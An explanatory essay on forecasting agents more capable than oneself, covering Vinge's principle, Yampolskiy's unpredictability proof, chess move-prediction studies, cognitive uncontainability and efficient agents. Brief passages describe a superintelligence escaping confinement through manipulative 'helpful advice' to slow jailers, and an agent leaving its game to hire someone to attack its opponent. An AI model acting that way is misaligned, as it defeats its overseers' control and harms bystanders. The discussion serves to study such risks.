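# Predicting agents far more intelligent than ourselves: what can be forecast about superintelligent decisions, and what cannot

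## What does it mean to predict an agent more capable than yourself?

People usually forecast what others will do by imagining themselves in the same position. This works tolerably well between equals, but less well when the other party is much more capable than the forecaster. Researchers now study this problem as a subject of its own because they would like to know what a machine far more intelligent than any human would do before anyone builds one. They draw on decision theory, computer science and economics, and also on science fiction, whose writers ran into the problem early, in the course of their work.

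Chess is a small-scale example of predicting a more capable agent. A club player facing a modern chess engine, a program that plays far better than any human champion, will often be wrong about its next move, but she can correctly predict that it will win. She also knows that it will never move a bishop along a rank or checkmate her with only a king.

Her guess at the next move is an **action forecast**, a prediction of which steps an agent will take. Her certainty of losing is an **outcome forecast**, a prediction of the result, whatever the steps. What she knows about the bishop and the bare king is a **bound**, a prediction of what will not happen.

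Each of these rests on different knowledge. To name the move, she would have to find it herself, which takes chess skill she lacks. To predict her defeat, she needs to know only that the engine plays to win and is very good at it. To state the bound, she needs only the rules, which forbid any player to move a bishop sideways. Bounds also exist in chemistry, an example cited in Roman Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). Chemists know the rules of their field well enough to be confident that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. But a bound is only as reliable as the forecaster's knowledge of the rules. Chess players know all the rules of chess, while nobody has a comparable set for human psychology, which Yampolskiy cites as a field where past discoveries have often been surprising.

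Much of the disagreement about whether superintelligence is "predictable" comes from using the word for all three kinds of forecast. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who argues for unpredictability, defines it as our inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which specific actions an intelligent system will take, even when we know its final goals. This definition concerns forecasts of actions, and he says explicitly that it allows for statistical forecasts that beat chance. He bases his argument on what writers now call Vinge's principle, the claim that one cannot predict exactly what a more capable agent will do in the area where it is more capable. The club player's combination of uncertainty about the moves and confidence about the result is called Vingean uncertainty.

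An **agent** is a system that chooses actions according to how well it expects them to serve some goal. The chess engine and the club player are both agents. A **superintelligence** is an agent that far exceeds the best humans in practically every field of thinking. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, defines it more briefly as "intelligence of far greater than human levels", but the breadth matters here because a person can still outdo a chess engine at everything except chess.

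A **rich domain** is an area with so many options that better strategies are still being discovered. Chess is a rich domain, but noughts and crosses isn't, because anyone can learn to play it perfectly in an afternoon. After that, no opponent can surprise them, however intelligent. The problem of predicting a more capable agent arises only in rich domains, which include war, business, science and most of what people care about.

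### Scoring a forecast

Honest forecasters express their uncertainty as probabilities. **Calibration** is how closely those probabilities match how often the events happen. About 70% of the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely come true.

Calibration alone is cheap. Suppose the engine has twenty legal moves and the club player gives each of them 5%. Exactly one of the twenty will happen, so her probabilities match the frequencies perfectly, and she has told her friend nothing. A useful score has to reward her for committing herself as well as for being honest. The commonest one comes from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. For each option, take the stated probability *p*, subtract 1 if the option happened or 0 if it did not, square the difference, and add up the squares:

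B = (p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + …

A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores 2. For yes-or-no questions, many people count only one of the two terms, which halves the scale. A forecaster who knows nothing and gives each of the 20 moves a 5% chance scores 0.95² + 19 × 0.05² = 0.95, whichever move the engine plays.

Suppose she instead sees an obvious recapture, gives it 62%, and gives each of the other nineteen moves 2%. If the engine recaptures, she scores about 0.15. If it plays something else, she scores about 1.35. If, over many such positions, the engine makes the obvious recapture 62% of the time, she averages about 0.61 and beats the know-nothing forecast. If the engine calculates further ahead and recaptures only 30% of the time, she averages about 0.99, which is worse than the know-nothing forecast. Forecasting a stronger player's actions always carries this risk, because the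 move that seems obvious to her may not be the one the stronger player chooses.

Her outcome forecast has no such problem. She gives 99% to an engine win and 1% to any other result, so when the engine wins, she scores 0.0002.

The same arithmetic works on forecasts about superintelligence, provided that they are clear and their dates have passed. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine", one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, within the twentieth century. Nobody did, so any probability above one half on that event scores worse than a coin flip. A single miss is weak evidence about Good's calibration, which only a long run of forecasts could reveal, and nobody has a long run of forecasts about superintelligence that events have settled.

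### An environment that does not hold still

A chessboard changes only when a player moves, and the rules stay the same throughout the game. Most environments are dynamic, which can mean three things, and each undermines forecasts in a different way.

Suppose a shipping company hands its route planning to a very capable AI. The environment changes regardless of what the planner does, as when storms form or harbours silt up. Even a forecaster who understood the planner perfectly would therefore make wrong predictions when her weather forecast was wrong.

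**The agent also changes its environment.** The planner's orders move fuel prices and crowd some ports while emptying others. The ten years of shipping records predate the planner, and the better it is, the less they resemble current conditions.

**Other agents respond.** Rival companies notice the new routes and adjust their own, perhaps with planners just as good. Each company's best route then depends on predicting rivals who are also predicting its choices, and better weather data doesn't make that easier.

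Chess contains the last two only in a limited form, because the engine changes the board and one opponent replies, under rules that never change. So the club player's confidence that she will lose does not automatically carry over to shipping, let alone politics. Yampolskiy quotes the researchers Iyad Rahwan and Manuel Cebrian, who argue similarly that complex AI agents show some behaviours only when they interact with the world and other agents, so a programmer who inspects one in isolation will miss them.

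### What Vinge claimed

The worry that a superior mind might be unforeseeable in principle has a well-documented origin. In 1966 the magazine *Analog* printed "Bookworm, Run!", an early Vernor Vinge story about a chimpanzee surgically raised to human intelligence, with a wireless link from his brain to an enormous database. Vinge thought the important story was the sequel, about the first *human* with an amplified mind, but he never wrote it. He once tried something similar, and the rejection letter from the editor John W. Campbell began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

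Campbell's objection applies only to forecasting particular actions. A story has to show its hero's particular choices, so a writer who gives a superhuman hero a clever plan must think of the plan first. His letter does not rule out predicting that the amplified man will get what he wants.

In a January 1983 column in *Omni*, reprinted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, Vinge expected people to create intelligences greater than their own soon. He compared the transition to the centre of a black hole and wrote that after it "the world will pass far beyond our understanding". As a science fiction writer, he also complained that setting a story more than a century ahead now required a nuclear war in between, to slow progress enough for the world to remain intelligible.

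The fullest statement is Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper written for a NASA-sponsored symposium. It makes several independent claims. On timing, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He allowed for four routes to it: a computer that "wakes up", a large network that wakes up together with its users, a very close interface between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain.

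Natural selection is slow because it tests solutions in the world itself. Humans solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if's" in their heads. Vinge argued that machines running the same kind of simulation faster still would open a gap as large as the one between humans and the lower animals, and would build their own successors on an even shorter time scale. In the shipping example, this corresponds to an agent that changes its environment so thoroughly that the old records become worthless.

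Vinge's claim about knowledge is that the arrival of such minds is "a point where our models must be discarded". The essay's best-known phrase, "an opaque wall across the future", is part of this claim. Vinge used it to describe what writers of technically careful science fiction had felt when they could extrapolate no further. Their experience is telling, but he offered no proof that nothing can be known beyond that point.

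Vinge still predicted, in the same essay, that confining a superintelligence would fail. He compared the superintelligence to a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. Vinge did not say what the advice would be, so he predicted the outcome without predicting the actions that would lead to it.

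Vinge also thought a sped-up human mind was the lesser case, which he called "weak superhumanity". Strong superhumanity would differ in kind, and speed alone would probably not produce it, just as a dog's mind run very fast for a thousand years would probably never reach a human insight. Even so, in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the magazine version of the essay, he expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate at widely varying bandwidths, some far beyond speech or writing, and wondered what would happen to the self when pieces of it can be copied and merged.

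The strength of Vinge's claim about knowledge varied with the year and the audience. In *Singular Visionary*, a *Wired* interview with Kelly (1995), he said that "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". Three years later the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on the idea from a group of writers and scientists. Several objected to the word "unknowable", including Nick Bostrom and Michael Nielsen, who thought that some features of such a future could be predicted. Vinge replied that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that its existence would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He called this the mild form of his claim and thought it "very credible". His intuition still favoured the strong form, but he admitted having no "killer argument" against Hanson's view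 that a human-level mind could understand higher ones at least in a general way. He also said that, contrary to a common misreading, he had never meant that anything becomes infinite.

Vinge did not expect superhumans to work out first causes or to compute effectively with infinite numbers. But he wrote in *Singularity* (1998) that the form of the world after the change was "not at all specified or restricted". He then ranked his favourite scenarios by likelihood, putting a very fast transition first and no singularity at all second.

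Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, wrote that most thoughtful people would grant that descendants a billion years from now are hard to envision. He found Vinge's timing radical, since Vinge expected the same degree of strangeness within a few years of the first superhuman machine, and saw little argument for it. If Vinge meant that progress speeds up with the processors involved, history seemed to offer little support. Progress had accelerated greatly over a hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and computers had sped up enormously over the last century without much effect on economic growth.

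Hanson also made the practical complaint that "unknowable" had become a mental block, and that fans of Vinge were scolding people who tried to think past it. Vinge answered that he liked to speculate about superhumans, and that if the transition was slow, doing so was "a matter of life and death". But he never quite gave up the stronger view. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) held that events after the transition were as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm", and that long-term planning made sense mainly for futures in which the transition never comes.

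Of the two forms, the mild one is worth keeping because it fits what Campbell saw and what the club player experiences, and is compatible with the forecasts Vinge kept making. The strong form would rule out forecasting outcomes and setting bounds, as well as forecasting actions, and Vinge supported it only with analogies and intuition.

In October 2026, a little over four years remain in Vinge's window. No existing system is a superintelligence in the sense used here, with a wide lead over the best people in practically every field. Within single fields, though, people have long faced the problem of predicting systems more capable than themselves. Yampolskiy points out that the developers of Deep Blue, the chess machine, and of AlphaZero, which plays Go, did not know what their systems would do on a given turn, only that they would try to win. One of Vinge's warning signs has also appeared.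 In 1998 he suggested watching for the moment when the builders of very powerful systems gave up deterministic software engineering for something closer to biology. The leading AI systems are now neural networks, which their developers train on data instead of writing out line by line. This is weak evidence about when superintelligence will arrive, but it means that developers already have to forecast the behaviour of systems whose workings they did not specify.

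## Why can its actions not be worked out in advance?

Suppose the club player could predict the engine's next move in any position, unaided and within the time limit of a normal game. She could then play those moves in a tournament and be as strong as the engine. She isn't that strong, so there must be positions in which she cannot predict its move.

This is the copying argument, the main support for Vinge's principle. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia about AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), presents the argument with Deep Blue as its example and restricts the principle to rich domains. In these domains, people who write a program that plays better than they do cannot predict its exact moves without a machine's help. Similarly, an agent that designs its own successor has to approve the design without knowing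 what the successor will see or do, so it can check only general statements, such as "whatever position the successor meets, it will choose a legal move".

The argument shows only that the club player will guess wrong somewhere, and that her wrong guesses lose her enough games to explain the difference in strength. It does not limit how many of the engine's moves she can predict. She could in principle foresee 38 of its 40 moves in every game and still lose every time, if the two she missed decided the game.

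### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy turned the copying argument into a short proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
3. A person who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

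Step 2 follows only if "accurately" in step 1 means predicting every decision in full detail. The proof therefore rules out only complete prediction. It doesn't rule out foreseeing nine decisions in ten, or merely doing better than chance. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) concede this in *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey of such theorems. They mark the proof as less than rigorous because it never defines "superhuman", and they leave open how much predictability, short of perfection, would be enough.

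Step 2 needs a time limit. A reader of Arbital pointed out that a person could carry out Deep Blue's computation with pencil and paper and so predict its exact moves. At roughly Deep Blue's speed of a hundred million positions a second, three minutes of computation cover 18 billion positions. A person working through one a minute without sleeping would need about 34,000 years. The objection is still correct, and forecasters do sometimes have more time than the agent. For example, a chess engine may have one second to choose its move while a player has an afternoon to predict it.

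Step 3 fails if the forecaster can run a copy of the agent. If she runs the same chess program on her laptop with the same settings and inputs (and the same random numbers, if it uses any), she can see every move it will make without getting any better at chess. Developers have copies of their own systems, so this exception applies in practice. A copy is less helpful outside board games, because it shows only what the agent does with the inputs she gives it. To learn what the shipping planner will order next month, she would have to give the copy data on next month's storms and rival bids. If the agent is dangerous, running a copy also carries some of the danger she wanted to foresee.

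Step 4 equates being smarter with being better at every decision, which is false in a solved game such as noughts and crosses. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, accepts that anyone can check a fixed noughts-and-crosses program line by line and know everything it will do. According to Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, the exception applies only if the agent's options stay inside the game. If the agent could turn some of its transistors into a radio, reach the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent, its domain would extend beyond the board to the room around it.

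With these conditions restored, the proof supports the narrower claim that people can't predict every choice of a more capable agent in a domain that people haven't solved, if they work unaided and have no more time than the agent. That claim is true, but we can infer little from it about how good an incomplete forecast can be.

### Theorems about programs in general

Yampolskiy also cites two older mathematical results that seem to settle the matter on their own. One is Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953. He proved that if the output of some programs has a property and the output of others lacks it, no single procedure can examine every possible program and always tell correctly whether its output has that property.

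If a checker could tell whether any given program will ever print the word *attack*, we could also use it to tell whether any program P finishes. We could write a new program that runs P silently and prints *attack* if P finishes, then run the checker on that program. But Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for all programs, whether they finish, so the checker cannot exist. The same argument applies to "harms someone" or any other behaviour. Brcic and Yampolskiy list as a corollary that nobody can always recognise from a program's code that a superintelligence is going to harm people.

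The proof of Rice's theorem does not depend on how intelligent a program is, and even very simple programs can be hard to predict. A few lines of code can search the positive whole numbers for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem, which states that no two cubes add up to a cube, and likewise for higher powers. Until Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s, nobody knew whether that program would ever stop. Rice's theorem also does not make any particular program unpredictable. A chess engine with a clock always finishes, so anyone can learn its move by running it, and engineers routinely prove facts about programs that they wrote with proof in mind. Rice's theorem rules out a universal checker, and so a guarantee covering any AI that anyone might build, but it does not make one particular system harder to forecast.

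The physicist Stephen Wolfram argued in 2002 that some processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that the quickest way to learn their state after a million steps is to carry out all million steps. By contrast, an astronomer can calculate where a planet will be in a thousand years without following it through every day in between. Wolfram's standard examples are rows of black and white cells that change colour by a rule short enough to fit on one line. These are simpler than any chess program, so irreducibility cannot be what separates a superintelligence from other systems. A faster computer can still run the steps sooner than the process itself does, and researchers have found that the large-scale behaviour of some irreducible systems is predictable even where the details aren't. Irreducibility is a reason to doubt promises of certainty, but it gives no reason to expect more surprises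 from a cleverer agent.

### How often do the guesses come true?

A small chance of error on each action compounds over a long series. If a forecaster predicts each move correctly with probability *p*, and her errors are independent, she predicts all 40 of a player's moves in a game with probability *p*⁴⁰. That is about one in a trillion if *p* is 50%, and about 67% if *p* is 99%. To have an even chance of predicting the whole game in advance, she would need to be right on 98.3% of the player's moves, and she would also have to predict the opponent's replies.

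Chess provides real values of *p*. The usual measure is move matching, which *Chess Performance Benchmarking* defines as the fraction of a player's moves that agree with an engine's choice. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, measured it on about half a million positions at each of nine skill levels, from games on the website Lichess. They left out the opening moves, which many players know by heart, and moves made in a rush at the end. Versions of the engine Stockfish matched the human move between 33% and 41% of the time. The match rate was highest between the strongest version tested and players rated 1900, well above the site's average of 1525.

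Because agreement is symmetrical, those players would also have been right about 41% of the time if they had guessed the engine's move by asking what they would play themselves. For players rated 1100, the figure was about five percentage points lower. An ordinary player can therefore predict a strong engine's next move roughly two times in five, which is far better than chance among thirty-odd legal moves but much too unreliable to forecast the whole game.

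The gap in ability explains less of the remainder than one might think, since many positions offer several good moves. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also compared versions of Stockfish and found that one looking 15 half-moves ahead agreed with one looking 11 ahead on only 69% of moves, and with one looking a single half-move ahead on 45%. Regan (2017), in *Chess and Informatics*, quotes a 1990 remark by Feng-hsiung Hsu and other chess-machine builders that the computer "reaches the same ends by different means". Yampolskiy suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence between the forecaster and the agent. The chess figures fit this rule poorly, because engines of nearly equal strength disagree on almost a third of moves, and the engine's choice predicts the human's move as poorly as the human's choice predicts the engine's.

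Forecasts improve more when the forecaster studies the agent's past behaviour. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a set of neural networks, called Maia, on 12 million human chess games at each skill level to predict the move a person would play rather than the best one. Maia predicted up to 52.9% of moves correctly, although it played far worse chess than Stockfish. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, reached 57.1% with a successor, Maia-3, on a test of 884,049 positions where the original scored 51.6%.

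Maia forecasts people whom machines can easily beat, which is the reverse of the task that matters here. Forecasts of the very best human players come closer. In *Matilda*, a single-author preprint, Carlson (2026) started from a version of Maia-3 and looked at fast games by players rated above 3000, a level that only a handful of people reach. Imitation alone predicted the player's move 60.1% of the time. When Carlson added Stockfish's calculations as evidence about each candidate move, the figure rose to 66.1%. The probabilities improved most in positions where imitation favoured a move that loses to a tactic and the player avoided it.

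In the 2020 experiments, by contrast, letting Maia calculate ahead made its forecasts of ordinary players' moves 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate. The two programs used the calculations differently, so the comparison is loose, but the pattern fits the copying argument. Past games are enough to forecast a player who relies on habit, but forecasting a player who calculates requires calculating about as well as that player does.

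Carlson's result is based on 105 players. He first had to remove accounts that belonged to chess programs or had broken the site's rules, and these made up at least three quarters of the raw data at that level. We can learn little from his smaller gains for players below 2800, because he had engine analysis for only a small part of their games. Even at 66.1% accuracy per move, a forecaster would predict 40 moves in a row correctly about once in 16 million attempts.

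### Options nobody has thought of

A club chess player knows every legal move but can still misjudge which one an engine will choose. In a richer domain, the forecaster may not even think of the action the agent will take. An agent is **cognitively uncontainable** if people cannot think of all the strategies it might use. This is usually because the agent is more capable than they are, but according to Arbital, a program that is worse than people overall can also surprise them by searching a part of the field they neglect. Most anecdotes about algorithms doing startling things are of this second kind.

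The most famous surprise of this sort came in March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game as a complete surprise to Lee and the commentators. DeepMind said afterwards that AlphaGo's model of human play had estimated the chance of a person choosing that move at about one in ten thousand. Two games later, Lee played a move that AlphaGo had rated just as unlikely, and he won that game, though AlphaGo won the match 4–1. Since the weaker player also surprised the stronger one, a single surprising move is poor evidence of a gap in ability.

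Schut and colleagues asked whether people can learn such ideas once a machine has found them. They searched the internal activity of AlphaZero, which had taught itself chess without human games, for patterns that corresponded to plans over several moves. They kept only the patterns that carried information missing from human games and that a second program could learn. Then they picked positions that showed each idea clearly and gave them as puzzles to four of the world's leading grandmasters.

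Each grandmaster first attempted one set of puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's calculations for them, and finally attempted a new set built on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores also measure how well excellent players can identify a stronger player's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
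| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Judging by the percentages, each set had 12 puzzles for the first three players and 16 for the fourth. Together the four solved 13 of 52 before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. These numbers are small, and the fourth player solved only one more puzzle after the lesson. Schut and colleagues warn that the puzzles varied in difficulty, so the second set may have been easier for some players. The positions were also unusually hard, so the 25% solved before the lesson is a poor guide to how often grandmasters foresee AlphaZero's moves in general.

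In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where a pawn could attack it at once. The move was meant to draw the pawn forward, which would expose the enemy king and make a queen sacrifice possible four moves later. The grandmaster missed this and moved the bishop directly to the square it would have retreated to. After seeing the calculation, the grandmaster called the idea clever. But understanding did not always lead players to the right answer. In the final round they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one, perhaps because familiar strategies still felt safer.

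Elite chess players also learn from engines in their ordinary training. The chess writer Albert Silver observed that these players now each have several games in which a very high share of their moves match an engine's, and he credited this partly to their study of engines. Meanwhile, the engines had become much stronger than they were ten years earlier. So a forecaster can learn what a stronger agent knew when she began to study it, but the agent keeps improving in the meantime.

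**Strong cognitive uncontainability** is a harder case, in which the agent uses facts that people lack, so they wouldn't recognise its strategy as a good one even if they saw it beforehand. Arbital's example is a person in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. They would understand running cold river water over the walls, but a drawing of an air conditioner would make no sense to them because they don't know the physics that makes it work. AlphaZero's bishop move isn't an example of this, since the grandmaster understood it as soon as the calculation was shown. But Schut and colleagues had discarded every idea that their second program couldn't learn, so we can't tell from their study how many of AlphaZero's ideas people would have been unable to understand.

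### Popper and Deutsch on future knowledge

The air conditioner example illustrates a general argument that the philosopher Karl Popper made in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). New knowledge strongly affects the course of history. Nobody can predict future discoveries by scientific methods, because anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. So nobody can predict the course of history where it depends on new knowledge.

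Popper's argument has the same form as the copying argument, since in both, anyone who could predict an idea would already have it. But Popper's also applies when the predictor is as capable as the agent it predicts. A superintelligence cannot predict its own plans in detail if they depend on discoveries it has not yet made.

The physicist David Deutsch develops the idea in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He distinguishes prediction, which follows from a good explanation of how something works, from prophecy, which claims to know what nobody can know yet. He points out that people in 1900 had no conception of the internet, so they could not have given it any probability.

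Popper's argument applies to the content of a discovery, so someone might still foresee that a discovery will come. In May 1961 John F. Kennedy proposed landing a man on the Moon before the decade was out. NASA didn't choose the method, a separate landing craft that would rejoin its mother ship in lunar orbit, until the following year. Kennedy correctly forecast the result at a time when nobody could have reliably described the steps.

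Deutsch also rejects the idea that some explanations are permanently beyond people. He holds that human minds are universal, meaning that a person with enough time and memory could understand anything that any mind can explain. An AI might think faster or remember more, but all its ideas would be of kinds that people could also have. If he is right, strong uncontainability always comes from a temporary lack of facts, like that of the eleventh-century householder, who could have been taught thermodynamics.

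Others doubt that the human brain, with its fixed size and short working life, can understand any explanation in a useful sense. If an explanation takes ten thousand years to read, no one can understand it in practice, even if a brain could do so given enough time. This dispute matters less for forecasting than it seems to, because an idea that a forecaster could grasp only after years of teaching is still missing from the possibilities she considers when she makes the forecast.

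### Where the options are known

The best reply to all of this is that an agent can surprise us only when it has several plausible options. All the models that McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg compared predicted moves more accurately in positions with one clearly superior move, because such moves are often obvious, like taking back a piece. Even when a model's top guess is wrong, a short list of its guesses often includes the right move. For Carlson's players rated above 3000, the move played was among Maia-3's 16 most likely candidates 99.7% of the time. Those players are human, and we shouldn't expect a list based on human play to include an engine's moves as reliably. However, an engine's move will always be on the full list of legal moves.

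Outside games, the laws of nature also limit what an agent can do, however intelligent it is. One argument for such limits is that we see no aliens in a large and old universe. If a sufficiently clever mind could travel faster than light, visitors could have reached us from much further away, and their absence would be harder to explain. Yampolskiy cites this as weak evidence about what the most powerful agents can do. It is weak because there may be few aliens or none.

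He also cites an opposing argument that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated twentieth-century methods, although they had the same kind of brain as we do. The argument adds that every generation has been tempted to think it has found the real laws of the universe. This is a good reason to distrust the least established parts of present knowledge, but a weaker reason to distrust the conservation of energy, which physicists have tested with methods that nobody used in the tenth century.

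So the same agent can surprise us more in some tasks than in others. A forecaster can list the sea routes the shipping planner could take between two ports and rule out any voyage that needs more fuel than the ship can carry. But she cannot list all the ways the planner might persuade a harbour authority to let its ships in first.

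## Can the result be predicted when the actions cannot?

A club player correctly guesses a strong engine's next move about two times in five, yet she almost always correctly predicts who will win. This seems odd, since the moves determine the result.

A thermostat set to 20°C will keep a room near 20°C all week, but nobody can predict exactly when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather, the oven and the number of visitors. An agent with a goal similarly picks whichever action serves the goal in the circumstances, so unforeseen circumstances change its actions much more than they change the result.

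Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a human example in *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences. A friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city she doesn't know. She can't predict any of his turns, but she is confident they will arrive because she believes he wants her to catch her flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city. She doesn't need a map, or even to know where they started.

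The essay also explains what it means for a weak player to believe that the world champion Garry Kasparov is better than some lesser grandmaster. She would guess the same move for both, whichever looks best to her. Her belief changes only the probability she gives to Kasparov winning.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Yudkowsky made the puzzle clearer with an imaginary opponent, named RandomBlue in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*. In every position, the club player writes down a probability for each move that Deep Blue might make. RandomBlue then picks its move at random using those probabilities. If she gave a recapture 62%, RandomBlue recaptures 62% of the time.

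Her forecast of RandomBlue's next move is therefore identical to her forecast of Deep Blue's. But she expects to lose badly to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue easily. RandomBlue's moves depend only on her own knowledge of chess, and it plays worse than she does because it sometimes picks her fifth or tenth choice, while she always plays the move she thinks best.

Strictly speaking, her beliefs contradict each other. The probability of a whole game is the product of the probabilities of its moves, each given the moves before it:

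P(game) = P(move 1) × P(move 2, given move 1) × …

If her forecasts for the two machines agree in every position, these products agree for every possible game, so the two machines must have the same chance of winning. A reasoner with unlimited computing power would notice the conflict. The club player can't add up so many games, so she forecasts each move and the result separately.

Suppose Deep Blue has to find the only winning move among ten, three times in a row, and all ten look alike to an observer. If she gives each move a 10% chance, the chance of finding all three winning moves is one in a thousand. That would be right for RandomBlue, which chooses at random, but it is far too low for Deep Blue. She doesn't know which move wins, but she is almost certain that Deep Blue will play it. If she could analyse the positions with a computer, she would shift her probabilities to the winning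 moves, and they would then agree with her forecast of the result. Until then, she should trust that forecast, because it rests on separate evidence, the machine's record against other players.

She should also draw different conclusions from a surprising move by each opponent. Deep Blue plays the move it rates highest. If it plays one she gave a 1% chance, the move is probably better than she thought, and she should expect to lose sooner. If RandomBlue plays the same move, it has probably drawn a bad one at random, and her chances improve.

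This reasoning can mislead someone who is wrong about which opponent they face. Deep Blue won its 1997 match against Kasparov by 3.5–2.5, as Regan records, but Kasparov won the first game. Near the end of that game, Deep Blue made a rook move that Kasparov and his team couldn't explain, and they concluded that the program was calculating much further ahead than they had thought. Murray Campbell, one of its builders, later told the writer Nate Silver that a bug had left the program unable to choose, so it had picked a move at random, as RandomBlue would.

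### From a rating gap to a probability

Chess players have a standard way to turn a difference in strength into a forecast. The physicist Arpad Elo designed the rating system that bears his name so that the gap between two ratings gives the stronger player's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

D is the stronger player's rating minus the weaker player's. If D is 800, the power of ten is 10⁻², or 0.01, so E is 1/1.01, about 0.99. If D is 1,600, the power is 10⁻⁴ and E is about 0.9999.

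We can compare this with the uncertainty about the moves by measuring both in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. For any set of options with probabilities *p*, the uncertainty is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p*. Thirty equally likely moves give log₂ 30, or 4.9 bits, the maximum for thirty moves. A player who gives her best guess a 40% probability and spreads the rest evenly over the other moves still has 3.9 bits of uncertainty. The table shows her uncertainty about the result if we ignore draws and treat the expected score as the chance of a win.

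| Rating gap | Expected score of the stronger player | Uncertainty about the result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 bit |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.80 bits |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.44 bits |
| 800 | 0.99 | 0.08 bits |
| 1,600 | 0.9999 | 0.0015 bits |

At a gap of 1,600 points, she is over two thousand times more uncertain about the next move than about the result. As the engine gets stronger, she becomes more certain of the result but no better at guessing its moves, a pattern called Vingean uncertainty.

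The bottom row is an extrapolation, though. Hardly anyone plays thousands of games against an opponent 1,600 points stronger, and engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines, so their ratings are only loosely comparable to human ones. At such small probabilities, events outside the game can also account for most of the uncertainty. If the program crashes and forfeits one game in a thousand, the uncertainty about the result rises eightfold, to about 0.012 bits.

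### Agents whose mistakes you cannot spot

A strange move is a sign of strength only if the player rarely makes mistakes that you could recognise. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent **instrumentally efficient** relative to you, within some domain, if its strategy always does at least as well by its own preferences as the best strategy you can think of. The agent is **epistemically efficient** relative to you if you can't predict in which direction its estimates will be wrong. It may not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but if you could tell in advance that its estimate would be 10% too high, the agent could have used the same reasoning to correct it.

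Efficiency lets a forecaster reject some predictions without making one of her own. Suppose a columnist predicts that the shipping planner will keep sending two half-empty ships to the same port every week. A reader sees that one full ship would be cheaper. If the planner is efficient relative to her, either it won't send two ships, or her plan has a flaw, or sending two has an advantage she missed. She still can't predict what the planner will do, because it may have a third plan that is better than both.

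The closest familiar example is the price of heavily traded shares. Prices are often wrong, but someone who claims to know reliably which large company's shares will move by 10% next month is almost certainly mistaken. Prices are only estimates, however, and according to Arbital, no known agent *chooses actions* this well outside very limited domains. An ordinary person should treat a modern chess program as efficient relative to herself, but a grandmaster with hours to think may sometimes find a better move. Large companies are far from efficient, since their share prices often jump when they drop a policy that investors had recognised for years as a mistake.

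Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* recommends picturing an efficient agent as a device that outputs whatever leads to its goal. This picture keeps people from explaining a chess engine's move by saying the engine likes pawns, but it doesn't show how much the agent can achieve.

One commenter on Arbital objected that few arguments about superintelligence need such a strong assumption, because the systems people usually discuss are better than humans in some ways and worse in others. The reply was that efficiency is very plausible given enough cognitive power. That may be true in the long run, but the objection matters when forecasting a system with uneven abilities. Its strange actions will include blunders as well as brilliant ideas, so a forecaster can't assume that every surprise is brilliant.

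### Trusting a design instead of a record

Deep Blue's programmers had reason to expect it to play good chess before it had won anything, because they knew how it chose its moves. The theory behind it goes back to the mathematician Claude Shannon, who described an ideal way to play in 1950. The player follows every possible continuation to the end of the game, marks each final position as won, drawn or lost, and works backwards, giving each earlier position the best result that the side to move can force. Nobody can carry this out for chess, but it explains why a program that searches part of the tree of possible continuations should play well.

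Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, want an equivalent of Shannon's tree for intelligence in general. They point out that such ideas are obvious only in hindsight. In 1836, for example, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board.

The hardest case is an agent that has to approve a more capable successor without knowing what the successor will do. Reasoning under this restriction is called **Vingean reflection**. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), the usual model of a rational agent, which calculates the expected benefit of every option and chooses the best, does not include this restriction.

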